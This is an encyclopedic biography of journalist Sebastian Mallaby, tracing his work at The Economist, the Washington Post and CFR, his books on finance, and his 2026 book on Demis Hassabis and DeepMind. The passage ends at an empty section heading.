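# Sebastian Mallaby: from The Economist to the Council on Foreign Relations and a book on DeepMind

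## Education, The Economist, the Washington Post and the Council on Foreign Relations

Sebastian Mallaby (born 1964) is a British journalist and author who has spent most of his career writing about economics, finance and foreign policy. He worked for The Economist and the Washington Post, and in 2007 he joined the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy think tank, membership organisation and publisher. The latest of his six books, *The Infinity Machine* (March 2026), is a biography of Demis Hassabis and a history of DeepMind. Television interviewers and podcast listeners now ask him about artificial intelligence because of the book.

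DeepMind is an AI company that began in London in 2010, became part of Google in 2014 and merged with another Google laboratory in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis, its co-founder and its chief executive until August 2026, was a child chess prodigy and video-game programmer who later shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Mallaby said on a CFR podcast with Rebecca Patterson, in the episode *The Modern Oppenheimer + Mailbag Contest Winners*, released just after the book's publication, that he always tries to portray a person and the landscape behind them. He had written about central bankers and investors that way long before he turned to AI, and he has no training as a computer scientist.

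### Oxford and The Economist

Mallaby attended Eton and then Oxford, where he took a first in modern history in 1986. He spent the next thirteen years at The Economist. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby* page, he wrote about foreign policy and international finance from London, covered Nelson Mandela's release and the collapse of apartheid in Africa, and worked in Japan as the country's political and economic consensus was breaking down. From 1997 to 1999 he ran the Washington bureau and wrote Lexington, the weekly column on American politics.

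The Economist prints nearly all of its articles, including the Lexington column, without a byline, so readers today cannot easily tell Mallaby's reports from his colleagues'. His book *After Apartheid: The Future of South Africa* (1992), which came out of his African posting, did appear under his own name, and the New York Times chose it as one of its notable books of the year. The book was partly a forecast, because the parties had not yet reached a settlement when he wrote it, and South Africa did not hold its first election open to all races until 1994.

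Mallaby is still connected to The Economist through his wife, Zanny Minton Beddoes, who is its editor in chief. This is a possible conflict of interest when the magazine covers his books or the companies in them.

### Columns with a name and editorials without one

In 1999 Mallaby moved to the Washington Post, where for eight years he wrote a column under his own name and sat on the editorial board, the group of journalists who write the newspaper's unsigned opinion pieces.

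A newspaper column gives its author's own view. In his column *Marketing Darfur* (2005), Mallaby wrote about Eric Reeves, a literature teacher at Smith College who had taken leave to campaign over the long war in Sudan. He began by recalling an earlier column he had written on Reeves's struggle with Madeleine Albright, who was then secretary of state. An editorial gives the newspaper's view. Board members discuss the position, one of them usually drafts the piece, and an editor may change it, so the result may be stronger or weaker than the drafter wanted. The Washington Post's editorial *Doing Better by Darfur* (2005) reviewed the promises Sudan's government had made to Colin Powell, Albright's successor, to rein in its death squads, let aid through and negotiate with rebels, and judged that none of them had worked. Either Mallaby or a colleague may have written it.

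Mallaby's editorials for the Post were unsigned, but the Pulitzer board cites editorial writers by name. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for 2005 lists him for "persistent and passionate editorials on the tragedy in the Darfur region". Tom Philp of the Sacramento Bee won that year for editorials about a flooded valley in California. Mallaby was a finalist again in 2007, and the *Finalist* page for that year cites his "eloquent, rigorously researched editorials on rising inequality in America". Three writers won that year for editorials on the damaged health of workers at Ground Zero. Both of Mallaby's nominations were in Editorial Writing, which is separate from Commentary, the category for columnists.

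The inequality nomination fits a run of ten editorials that The Washington Post published in 2006. In the last, *Seize the Chance*, the editorial board accepted that unequal rewards push people to work and innovate. But it argued that too much inequality lets a successful elite shut itself off from competition, that economists had found no evidence of faster growth in more unequal societies, and that Congress could reduce inequality and raise efficiency at the same time.

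Mallaby's columns suggest that most of that was his own opinion. In November 2005 he urged Democrats to stop designing policies for middle-class worries about globalisation, since "the core problem is class, which increasingly is destiny". He complained that they defended Medicare, the health programme for the old, as firmly as Medicaid, the one for the poor, although some of Medicare's money goes to rich pensioners. In another column he wrote that abolishing a quarter of the subsidies in the tax code would free about $180 billion a year, enough for a large increase in the tax credit that tops up low wages and a cut in the payroll tax. He expected no loss of jobs or growth. The editorial rests on the same claim that redistribution, done well, does not harm the economy. The unsigned work is therefore reasonable evidence of what he thought, at least on inequality.

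### "The Reluctant Imperialist"

Mallaby's most disputed piece from these years was *The Reluctant Imperialist* (2002), a six-page comment in CFR's journal, *Foreign Affairs*. In it, half a year after the September 11 attacks, he asked what rich countries should do about failed states, whose governments can no longer keep order.

Mallaby began with the danger that civil wars posed to other countries. A World Bank study of 52 conflicts had found that civil wars begun after 1980 lasted three times as long as those of the previous two decades, and countries in civil war exported drugs, crime, migrants and terrorism. Great powers had once responded to such threats with conquest, but after 1945 they relied on foreign aid and later on nation building, which meant outside help in setting up elections, courts, police and the other parts of a working state.

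Mallaby thought both aid and nation building had worked in some places. Uganda, whose government was determined to develop the country, had cut poverty by 40 percent in a decade with the help of aid. But in Chad, the World Bank had spent years designing a special fund to keep oil revenue for health and education. Within six months of the fund's unveiling in 2000, the government had diverted $4.5 million to buy arms. Nation builders could cite Mozambique as a success, but in Angola defeated rebels ignored the 1992 election, and in Cambodia the loser of the 1993 vote held on to power by force.

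From this record he concluded that "a new imperial moment has arrived", with the United States bound to lead. He proposed something much milder than the phrase suggests, an international reconstruction fund governed like the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Rich countries would pay, an American-led board would decide where to send troops and experts, and neither China nor Russia could veto a mission. He rejected a purely American empire and wrote that the fund would not amount to an imperial revival. As for the expense, the United States had spent $15 billion on military intervention in the Balkans between 1991 and 2000, compared with the $40 billion in emergency money that Congress authorised right after September 11.

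That comparison helps his case only if rebuilding states prevents terrorism, and Gary Dempsey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked this link within weeks. *Old Folly in a New Disguise* (Dempsey 2002) named Mallaby among the journalists promoting empire as America's best defence. Dempsey pointed out that fifteen of the nineteen hijackers came from Saudi Arabia, which was neither poor nor collapsed. American missions had also given terrorists and militias targets. A truck bomb killed 241 people at the Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983, and 18 soldiers died in one battle in Mogadishu ten years later. Dempsey proposed deterrence instead, so that a government harbouring terrorists would expect to lose power. Where there was no government, he thought terrorists were easier to reach because nobody protected them.

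Later evidence from Somalia partly supports Dempsey. Ken Menkhaus, writing in the autumn of 2003, observed that the country had no functioning state and yet had not become the al-Qaeda base that many officials expected. He argued that terrorist networks did better in weak, corrupt states such as Pakistan, Yemen and Kenya, where foreigners blend in and sovereignty keeps American special forces at a distance. In Somalia foreigners stand out, and someone may turn them in for money. One suspect in the 1998 embassy bombings was seized in Mogadishu in March 2003, but he had lived there for more than four years, which Menkhaus conceded was worrying. His findings weaken Mallaby's claim about terrorism but do not affect the argument about long civil wars. Menkhaus also did not want America to stay out of failed states. He feared half-hearted nation building, because it produces the weak states that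 terrorists prefer, and on that point he was closer to Mallaby than to Dempsey.

Critics on the left objected to the word empire. Selfa (2002), in *A new colonial "age of empire"?*, counted Mallaby among the neoconservatives, a poor description of someone who was asking for a multilateral fund. Selfa's argument about causes was stronger. Somalia collapsed after the fall of a dictatorship that Washington had backed, whereas Mallaby's explanation of state failure focused on war, population growth and bad rulers and included little about what outside powers had done. The novelist Amitav Ghosh raised a practical difficulty in The Nation's *Imperial Temptation* (2002). A rebel leader had once asked him how many deaths it would take to bring the Americans in. Ghosh was writing about empire in general, but a permanent fund with troops would seem to give rebels the same incentive to provoke intervention.

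### The Council on Foreign Relations

In 2003 Mallaby took leave from the Post to be a senior fellow at CFR and write *The World's Banker*, his book on the World Bank. He returned to CFR in 2007 with three titles, announced in *Washington Post Columnist and Author Sebastian Mallaby Named Head of Geoeconomics Center*. He became deputy director of the think tank's research programme, Paul A. Volcker senior fellow for international economics, and director of the Maurice R. Greenberg Center for Geoeconomic Studies, which examines how economic and political forces together shape world affairs. The fellowship is named after the Federal Reserve chairman who brought down American inflation in the early 1980s. Mallaby was still directing the Greenberg Center in July 2011. He moved to London in 2014, and of the three titles, CFR's current biography lists only the fellowship.

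For an author, the fellowship is the valuable part, because a think tank pays a senior fellow to study a subject and the result can be a book, while a newspaper pays a columnist to fill a space by a deadline. In its announcement, CFR listed a book on hedge funds as part of the new job, along with a column for the Post every two weeks. A fellow can also meet the officials, executives and scholars CFR brings together, and later ask them for interviews on behalf of an institution they know. The drawback is that he may come to belong to the same circle as the people he writes about.

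Mallaby has also held other roles while at the Council on Foreign Relations. An older version of the Council's *Sebastian Mallaby* page mentions two years as a contributing editor of the Financial Times. The current version lists him as an adviser to two venture firms, Clocktower Ventures and 201 Ventures, an interest relevant to his writing about technology investors.

In 2015 Mallaby helped to found InFacts, a website that campaigned for Britain to stay in the European Union ahead of the referendum of June 2016. According to InPublishing, the idea came from a meeting of senior journalists at the home of Hugo Dixon, a financial journalist, soon after the 2015 general election. Mallaby was one of three unpaid directors and also gave money. InFacts published its donors' names, refused funds from political parties and campaigning organisations, and let no individual supply more than a fifth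 of its donations. It described its work as "the fact-based case" for membership, a phrase that bothered professional fact-checkers. Poynter (2016) noted that the site aimed most of its scrutiny at the Leave side, and Dixon told Poynter that he and his colleagues were not fact-checkers. The complaint has some merit, though InFacts never hid which side it was on. By 2017 InFacts' *People* list no longer included Mallaby on the editorial board.

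More recently he and Rebecca Patterson, another senior fellow, have co-hosted *The Spillover*, a weekly CFR podcast on how world events affect markets and policy. Their first episode, *Japan's Heavy Metal PM + Political Threats to Markets + China's Sad Horse*, covered politics and debt in the United States, Britain, Japan and France. On 7 October 2026 the two reviewed their forecasts for the year. Patterson presented the next two episodes without him, and by late October the show's description named only her.

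Each episode page of the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Spillover* carries a notice that the opinions are those of hosts and guests, and that CFR "takes no institutional positions on matters of policy". Mallaby wrote unsigned editorials giving the Post's opinion, but he signs everything he writes at CFR. His proposals there are therefore not CFR policy, and other fellows may disagree with them. The notice does not make him neutral, and CFR still chooses whom to employ and what to publish.

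His signed work makes the views he brought to his later subjects fairly clear. He trusted American-led expert institutions more than the United Nations, accepted markets but wanted the tax system to soften their results, and was willing to take sides in public. He mostly argued from studies and events that a critic could look up, as Dempsey's quick reply shows. Little of this work depended on continued access to one powerful person, so it is a poor guide to how he treats a source he depends on.

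## The books on the World Bank, hedge funds, Alan Greenspan and venture capital

The four books Mallaby published between 2004 and 2022 relied on years of interviews with a president of the World Bank, a chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the managers of hedge funds and venture capital firms. He also argued a case in each book, and people who knew the subjects well disputed it.

### *The World's Banker* and the Bujagali dam

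Mallaby had long been interested in global poverty but saw no way to write about it for a broad audience until he found James Wolfensohn, president of the World Bank from 1995 to 2005. Wolfensohn had represented Australia at the Olympics, played the cello at Carnegie Hall and made more than $100 million on Wall Street. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2005), Mallaby recalled that when he asked for a meeting, he had to fly from Washington to Canterbury, where he found Wolfensohn in a seminar room with the archbishop, an Indian swami and the singer Bono. According to *A Review of The World's Banker* by Peter Bosshard of the campaign group International Rivers, Mallaby conducted more than two hundred long interviews for the book and spent nearly twenty hours with Wolfensohn.

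In *The World's Banker* (2004, revised 2006), Mallaby asked what the World Bank, which was then lending about $20 billion a year to developing countries, could do about poverty and why it was so slow. He credited Wolfensohn, the bank's president, with confronting corruption and debt relief, which earlier presidents had avoided, and with moving senior staff out of Washington. He blamed Wolfensohn for a management shake-up that lost more goodwill than it was worth, and for encouraging poor countries to attempt everything at once. Mallaby wanted each government to choose its priorities, because a new power plant transforms a country whose factories have no electricity but adds much less where the supply is already adequate.

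The disputed part of the book is Mallaby's argument that campaign groups' demands on the environment, resettlement and indigenous peoples had made the Bank's loans so troublesome that countries with a choice borrowed elsewhere. Infrastructure fell from 36 to 29 percent of the Bank's lending in Wolfensohn's first five years, and the Bank's lending at commercial rates dropped by more than half in the year to June 2000. As Mallaby noted, private capital was also pouring into the larger developing economies at the time, so the campaigners' demands cannot explain the whole decline.

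Mallaby's main example was a dam planned at Bujagali in Uganda, near the source of the Nile. International Rivers, based in Berkeley, California, had fought it for years. When he visited in May 2003, Mallaby telephoned the group's campaigner, Lori Pottinger, who was reluctant to help him find local opponents. He went anyway to her Ugandan partner, the National Association of Professional Environmentalists (NAPE), and learned that it had twenty-five members, "not exactly a broad platform from which to oppose electricity for millions". With a Ugandan sociologist translating, he spent three hours interviewing people at the site, who were happy to take the compensation and move. The only objectors lived just outside the perimeter and would get nothing.

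The campaigners remember these encounters differently. Pottinger wrote to Mallaby that he had been vague about who he was, and that she was careful with strangers because Uganda's president had threatened to "open war" on people who delayed industrial projects. NAPE's director, Frank Muramuzi, told Terri Hathaway in *An Interview with NAPE* that Mallaby had claimed International Rivers sent him. Muramuzi also said that NAPE was a professional association that vetted its applicants, which makes the size of its membership a poor measure of public support. Villagers who had already moved were still waiting three years later for land titles, a school and a clinic. This does not contradict what Mallaby heard, because he spoke to people who had been given promises but had not yet moved.

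Jim MacNeill, who was not part of the campaign, raised a more damaging objection. He had chaired the World Bank's Inspection Panel, an independent body that investigates complaints from people affected by Bank projects. In a letter to Foreign Policy, which had published an article by Mallaby making the same case, he wrote that the panel had found the Bank in compliance with most of its important safeguard rules at Bujagali. He said the dam was stopped first by suspected corruption, which led the Bank's board to interrupt its review in July 2002, and then by the withdrawal of the American developer, AES, which had to cut its capital spending. MacNeill also disputed Mallaby's figure of more than $200 million a year for the cost of safeguards, saying that environmental and social rules accounted for only a small fraction of it.

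Both sides could cite a study on price. The *Uganda* page of the CAO, which handles complaints about the World Bank Group's private-sector projects, records that consultants hired by the Group judged Bujagali the cheapest way to meet Uganda's future needs. An analysis for International Rivers put the overcharge in the developer's contract at $260 million, according to the River Resource Hub. The two findings are compatible, since Bujagali could be the cheapest option even if the contract was overpriced.

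Uganda did build the Bujagali dam, under a new financing deal, and it opened in 2012. According to the International Energy Agency's *Uganda Case Study* (2024), it displaced more than 100 megawatts of diesel generation, cut the marginal cost of power by over 65 percent and came to supply 45 percent of the country's electricity. But tariffs were high for the region, and in 2018 the government had to refinance more than $400 million of the project's loans to prevent further increases. Mallaby was right that Uganda needed the dam, but he was much less convincing when he wrote that Californians had deprived millions of Ugandans of electricity. Bosshard reported that Mallaby conceded most of International Rivers' points about Bujagali in a public debate.

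Mallaby stood by his general argument. At the Carnegie Council he said that complaints about the Bank's accountability were "a bit rich" coming from campaign groups, because governments, most of them elected, oversee the Bank. He added that Wolfensohn had spent five years courting the groups, even seating a leading critic beside him at dinner, yet protesters in 2000 attacked the Bank as fiercely as the International Monetary Fund. This is good evidence that concessions did not placate the critics, but it doesn't show whether their complaints were justified.

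### *More Money Than God*

A hedge fund is a lightly regulated private investment fund that can borrow and can bet on falling prices. When Mallaby published *More Money Than God* in 2010, he thought hedge funds were safer for the public than large banks, several of which governments had rescued two years earlier. Many people at the time thought hedge funds were more dangerous than banks. Mallaby told a Council on Foreign Relations audience in 2010 that the funds' secrecy had attracted him as a reporter, because they felt like the last uncharted territory in finance. The publisher's description mentions three hundred hours of interviews. The book won a Loeb Prize for business journalism in 2011.

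His case rests on incentives. A hedge fund manager usually keeps personal savings in the fund, and after a bad year typically earns a reduced performance fee, or none, until investors have recovered their losses. He also does not expect a government rescue. A trader at a large bank may own the bank's shares but does not risk his savings in the pool of money he manages. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Government Should Encourage Investment in “Small Enough to Fail” Hedge Funds*, the average hedge fund therefore borrowed only one or two times its investors' capital, while brokers such as Goldman Sachs and Lehman Brothers were leveraged thirty to one before the crisis.

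If a firm holds assets worth *L* times its equity (the owners' own money), a fall of 1/*L* in the value of those assets wipes the owners out. With $1 billion of equity and $30 billion of assets, a fall of about 3.3 percent is enough. A fund that has borrowed as much as its investors put in holds $2 billion of assets for each $1 billion of equity, so it takes a fall of 50 percent. If it has borrowed twice as much as they put in, it takes a fall of 33 percent. The gap is very large, even though in practice lenders may demand their money back well before that point, and a fund holding a few volatile shares can lose 30 percent far more easily than a bank holding government bonds.

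Long-Term Capital Management is the hardest case for the thesis. Two Nobel laureates in economics were partners in this American hedge fund, which lost most of its $4.8 billion of capital in 1998. According to the New York Review of Books, the Federal Reserve turned to private money to save the firm, and over a dozen institutions, banks among them, received a request to put in capital and assume control. A 1999 report by American financial regulators put the fund's assets at more than 25 times its capital at the start of 1998, so a 4 percent fall in their value would have wiped out that capital. The partners had also put much of their own wealth into the fund, which Mallaby expects to make managers careful.

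Taxpayers paid nothing, which is a point in his favour. But the Federal Reserve stepped in because it feared that a disorderly collapse would hurt other firms, so this fund was not small enough to fail. Amaranth Advisors, also covered in the book, lost about $6 billion on natural gas in 2006 and closed without a rescue. The difference lay in how much the funds had borrowed and how many other institutions they could pull down, and had little to do with their managers' incentives. A policy of encouraging hedge funds would have to limit both the borrowing and the risk to other institutions.

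Reviewers mostly accepted the argument about 2008. One review, reproduced by the Iowa City Public Library, called the thesis "largely on the money", since many funds had collapsed that year without costing taxpayers money. Peter Luff, in an academic review, admired the journalism but thought that Mallaby's closeness to his subject made detached reflection difficult. That closeness was also little help in learning about insider trading, which managers were unlikely to admit in an interview. Mallaby told the Los Angeles Times in 2010 that insider trading "might be a big part of why some funds get big returns", but that it did not explain the industry's success in general. SAC Capital, one of the best-known funds of the period, pleaded guilty to insider trading three years later.

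### *The Man Who Knew*

Alan Greenspan chaired the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, from 1987 to 2006. In *The Man Who Knew* (2016), Mallaby rejected a common explanation of the 2008 crash, that Greenspan had trusted markets too much to see the danger. Greenspan himself had told Congress after the crash that he had found a flaw in his view of the world. Mallaby researched the book for five years with Greenspan's cooperation, and could also draw on Greenspan's early writing and the transcripts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings, which it publishes after five years.

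Greenspan had worried since the start of his career about asset bubbles, in which the price of shares or houses rises far beyond what their earnings or rents can justify. In a 1959 paper he argued that share prices influence how much companies invest, so a boom and crash in the stock market can spread to the whole economy. In December 1996, as chairman, he publicly asked how anyone could tell when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. By Mallaby's account, he understood the problem and chose not to act, because inflation was easier to measure and control. The public would support a central bank that kept prices stable, but not one that deliberately reduced the value of people's houses and savings.

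*The Man Who Knew*, Mallaby's biography of Greenspan, won the Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year Award for 2016 and the George S. Eccles Prize the year after. Its account of what Greenspan knew is persuasive because it rests partly on his own writing from decades before anyone blamed him for the financial crisis. It is less clear whether higher interest rates would have helped.

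Ben Bernanke, who succeeded Greenspan, doubted it. In a January 2010 speech, he compared countries and found that differences in monetary policy explained only about 5 percent of the differences in how fast house prices had risen. He thought tighter regulation of lending was the better remedy. Bernanke was also defending his own record, because he had joined the Federal Reserve's board in 2002, but the last part of Greenspan's term supports his view. Greenspan raised the short-term interest rate from 1 to 4.5 percent between June 2004 and January 2006, but long-term rates, which American fixed-rate mortgages follow, hardly moved, and house prices kept rising.

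A much bigger increase, made earlier, would presumably have stopped the boom, but it would also have eliminated jobs when unemployment was about 6 percent and inflation was low. The crash eliminated far more jobs, as Mallaby could reply, but nobody in 2003 could know how large it would be. His sources show why Greenspan held back, but they cannot show what would have happened if he had acted.

### *The Power Law*

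*The Power Law* (2022) is about venture capital, which is money invested in young companies in exchange for part-ownership. While writing it, Mallaby was a distinguished scholar at the Computer History Museum in California. The museum described the project as a history of the industry and an assessment of its effect on prosperity and growth, and on how growth is shared among regions and countries. As before, he relied heavily on interviews, here with investors and the founders they had backed.

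The title refers to a pattern in which a few cases account for most of the total. Mallaby's main figures come from Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture funds. Those funds backed about 7,000 start-ups between 1985 and 2014, and deals making up 5 percent of the capital produced 60 percent of the returns. A dollar invested in those deals returned nearly thirty times as much as a dollar invested in the rest. In the S&P 500 share index, the best 5 percent of industry groups accounted for only 9 percent of performance in 2018. Mallaby's Horsley Bridge figures match the firm's data as published in 2015 by Chris Dixon, a venture investor, who reported that 4.5 percent of the money produced about 60 percent of the returns. Mallaby evidently rounded 4.5 to 5.

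A venture capitalist can lose at most the money he invests, while one success may repay it a hundred times. It therefore makes sense for him to back unlikely ideas with huge potential and expect most of them to fail. Mallaby uses this logic to explain much of the behaviour in the book that looks reckless from outside.

Mallaby argues more broadly that investors made Silicon Valley what it is by connecting people. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* in 2026, he compared investors to bees moving between flowers, because they have a financial reason to carry ideas, staff and money from one company to another. An early example in the book is Arthur Rock, a New York financier who in 1957 helped eight unhappy engineers leave their employer together and arranged backing for the company they started, Fairchild Semiconductor. Former Fairchild employees later founded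 Intel and many other firms.

It is hard to know how much credit venture capitalists deserve for Silicon Valley's success. The Valley also had Stanford University and large military contracts, and venture firms choose companies that already look promising, so those companies' later success does not measure what the investors added. Because a few investments produce most of the returns, it is also hard to tell skill from luck. Ramana Nanda, Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson found in 2020 that venture firms with early successes continued to outperform others, and attributed this largely to the better deals that a good reputation brings. Mallaby responds with case histories. When Tom Perkins backed the biotechnology company Genentech in the 1970s, he had it test its riskiest scientific step before spending much money. That looks like skill, but a handful of famous successes cannot show how common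 such skill is.

The New York Times ran Jennifer Szalai's review under a headline calling the book "a Funder-Friendly Look at the World of Venture Capital". The label fits the book's point of view, since Mallaby introduces most founders as their investors met them. But it fits the chapters on Uber and WeWork less well, because there he blames investors for giving founders money without supervising them. His advisory roles at Clocktower Ventures and 201 Ventures make the charge somewhat more credible, but the Council on Foreign Relations lists them without dates, so he may have taken them up after he finished the book.

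### One character for each subject

In all of these books, Mallaby explains a subject that most readers would find dry through people whose ambitions they can follow. *The World's Banker* and *The Man Who Knew* each focus on one man, while the histories of hedge funds and venture capital move from one investor to the next.

At the launch of *The Infinity Machine*, someone asked Mallaby to compare the leading figures in hedge funds, venture capital and AI. He thought venture capitalists differed from the other two, because a hedge fund manager can work from data and an AI researcher from code, and neither needs to talk to people much. He repeated a joke that Louis Bacon, a hedge fund manager who sat behind a lot of screens, was already so insular that buying a private island made no difference. A venture capitalist is betting on a human being who "can yell at you, and can run away". The comparison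 is rough, and Mallaby's own portrait of Hassabis, whose colleagues called him the Jedi for his powers of persuasion, does not fit it very well.

Mallaby said at the same event that, in return for this access, he lets his subjects read the manuscript and comment, a practice he began with Greenspan. The book remains independent, he said, and "I'm not promising to change a comma." A long argument usually follows. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Greenspan found the book not always positive but accurate. Hassabis was less pleased with one chapter of the book about him. This practice catches factual errors and leaves the author in control, but he may still write more gently if he knows that his subject will read every page.

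The method works best for motives and decisions, and is much weaker on causes. Someone who was present can explain what he wanted, whom he distrusted and which choice he nearly made, and Mallaby can check that account against minutes or old papers where they exist. But Greenspan could not tell him what higher interest rates would have done to house prices, and no venture capitalist knows how his companies would have done with a different investor.

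People who took no part in the decisions fare worst in Mallaby's books. Peter Rosenblum (2005), reviewing *The World's Banker*, called it "an insiders' tale" and gave the example of an oil pipeline in Chad that the World Bank supported. Mallaby had portrayed Ellen Brown, the anthropologist Exxon employed to deal with the villages, as a heroine. When Rosenblum travelled with her in May 2004, villagers angry about broken promises and poor compensation were taking it out on her. He also recalled that when a campaigner asked a senior World Bank official how the Bank would hold Chad to its agreements, the official replied, "You will make us." Chad later broke its promises about spending the oil money, and in 2008 the Bank ended its part in the project.

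## How he came to write about DeepMind, and what his access produced

*The Infinity Machine* grew out of Mallaby's research for *The Power Law*, his book on venture capital. He went to many technology conferences for that book and kept seeing Demis Hassabis at the European ones. He told the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that Hassabis looked like the guy next door until he got on stage, where he talked about physics, philosophy and the history of film as readily as computer science. Mallaby thought he would make a great character.

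### Go, proteins and the title

Mallaby came to the subject through DeepMind's two best-known programs. AlphaGo beat one of the world's strongest Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold became by far the most accurate predictor of protein shapes in 2020. He noticed that both worked on problems with an enormous number of possibilities.

Mallaby told Ferriss that protein folding adds 130 zeros to the number for Go. This is right if he meant the number of legal positions on Go's 19-by-19 board, which is about 10^170. A protein starts as a chain of amino acids that folds up, and a common estimate gives a typical chain 10^300 possible shapes. The number of orders in which stones could fill the Go board is much larger. The first player has 361 choices, the second has 360, and so on, which gives 361!, or about 10^768.

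No computer can check that many possibilities one by one. A machine that had checked a billion billion positions every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it had to look at only a tiny share of the possible continuations. AlphaFold learned from known protein structures and then predicted the shape of a new chain directly, without this kind of search. The numbers are finite, so the "infinity" in the title is an exaggeration, and the comparison between the two programs is loose, but both gave useful answers where checking every possibility was impossible.

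Mallaby says mastering a difficult topic is the easy part of writing a book, because it only takes time and effort. He worries more about picking the wrong topic. He looks for a subject that people care about or should care about, and a personality who can carry the story, and he checks that no other author has a rival project. Hassabis had been obsessed with AI since his teens, when it could do almost nothing, so the story of his career could cover the whole history of modern AI. Despite Mallaby's check for rivals, a competing book appeared in 2024. *Supremacy*, by the journalist Parmy Olson, was about Hassabis and OpenAI head Sam Altman, and it won that year's Financial Times business book prize.

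Mallaby still thought of AI as a fringe subject when he pitched the book to Hassabis in early November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Mallaby went to see Hassabis as it was going viral, and Hassabis told him "this is war" and said OpenAI had parked its tanks on DeepMind's front lawn. Mallaby admits that the timing was luck. It let him hear Hassabis's reaction before anyone knew how the race would go.

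### Thirty-five hours

At a Council on Foreign Relations event for the book's launch, Mallaby said he lost count of his time with Hassabis after thirty hours and guessed the total was about thirty-five. He also spoke to about a hundred other people, inside and outside DeepMind, and worked on the book for nearly four years. Hassabis gave him far more time than James Wolfensohn had given him for *The World's Banker*.

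Hassabis often met him in a dusty room above a pub in north London, where nobody else ever went. Mallaby says in Brunswick Review's *Can a Great Person Be Good?* that they talked for two hours at a time, every month or so, and the magazine's introduction mentions dozens of meetings. His own total of thirty-five hours does not quite fit these descriptions, since it amounts to seventeen or eighteen two-hour meetings, or roughly one every two months between the pitch and publication. The pitch and publication were only three years and four months apart, so "nearly four" years must include work he did before he approached Hassabis. The Wire gives three years.

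The Council on Foreign Relations' catalogue entry, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), advertises "unprecedented access", which is vaguer than a number of hours and which nobody can check in the same way.

One story shows what Mallaby's access produced. After two years of work on protein folding, DeepMind had the best system in the world, and the head of the team wanted to declare success and move on. Hassabis wanted predictions accurate enough to help design medicines. He sat in on the scientists' meetings and listened to how easily they came up with new things to try. They still had plenty of ideas, so he continued the project and put John Jumper, who later shared the Nobel Prize with him, in charge. Only a participant could have told Mallaby about this test. But the meetings are famous because the project succeeded, and the story doesn't show how often such fluent discussions lead nowhere.

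Mallaby did not interview Altman, which leaves a gap in his research. He spoke to people who had worked with Altman, and talked a lot with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. Mallaby's own remarks are not neutral either. Explaining at the launch why he had chosen Hassabis, he said that Altman "does not have a degree, let alone a Nobel Prize". The book is therefore likely to be more reliable on DeepMind than on its main rival, OpenAI.

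### Project Mario

Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in early 2014 for £400 million. Many in London's technology industry thought he had sold too early, but Mallaby calls the deal a victory because Hassabis persuaded Californians to put nearly a billion dollars a year into research in London. The drawback was that Google would own whatever DeepMind invented, including any superintelligence.

For years Hassabis and his co-founders tried to turn DeepMind into a separate organisation that Google would still fund but not fully control. Mallaby devotes a chapter to this attempt, which was called Project Mario, and the magazine Colossus published an excerpt about it.

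The outline of DeepMind's talks with Google was public before Mallaby began work on the book. In May 2021 Olson, then at the Wall Street Journal, reported that the founders had proposed, among other things, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google turned them down. Hassabis told his staff that the talks were over and that a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

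Google's refusal is easy to understand, because DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 and a parent company that covers losses that large will expect to control the results. Mallaby defends the 2014 sale by arguing that DeepMind needed far more capital than it could have raised alone. That need also left Hassabis with little to bargain with when he asked to leave.

The outcome mattered for safety because an independent board could have held back a system that Google wanted to release for commercial reasons, though it is less clear that the board would have held firm. OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal control of the company, but when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, pressure from staff and investors brought him back within five days. An independent DeepMind would also have needed outside money and computing power to compete after ChatGPT. Digitopoly's *Book review* (2026) concludes from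 Mallaby's comparison of Google and OpenAI that neither handled its public obligations better.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI laboratory in California. Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, presented the merger to employees in *Google DeepMind* as a way to make progress faster and more safely.

The chapter on Project Mario is the one that displeased Hassabis, and Mallaby kept it in.

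### "Can a great person be good?"

Mallaby told Brunswick Review that this is the book's central question. Hassabis had a religious upbringing and wants to be good, but he is also building a technology that will hurt some people, inside a large company with rivals to beat. Mallaby describes him moving through several theories about how to make AI safe, including Project Mario and international agreement. According to Mallaby, Hassabis suggested the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023.

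None of these gave him the control he wanted, and by the end of the book he can only ask people to trust him to steer responsibly. Mallaby calls this "not really that reassuring".

Mallaby's long conversations with Hassabis helped most in explaining why he carries on. A reporter without that access could have established that Project Mario had failed, but not how Hassabis lived with it. Mallaby asked him what gave him the right to build AI at all. Hassabis answered that he felt reality "screaming" at him to be understood when he read scientific papers in the middle of the night, and that understanding nature would bring him closer to whatever intelligence might have created it. Mallaby adds the practical defence that if Hassabis left for a professorship at Princeton, which he sometimes daydreams about, someone else would run Google DeepMind and the world would be no safer.

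An obvious weakness of the practical defence is that everyone in the race can use it. The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man* quotes Mallaby's statement that Hassabis, after ChatGPT, "saw no choice but to rush forward", and calls this account of his constraints plausible but perhaps convenient. On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, the post *Book review* praises the history of DeepMind but notes that Mallaby leaves another question unanswered. Hassabis sees himself as a pure scientist and also as Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science fiction novel who commands humanity's war against an alien species, and the reviewer wonders whether the second ambition gets in the way of the first.

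### Admirers and critics

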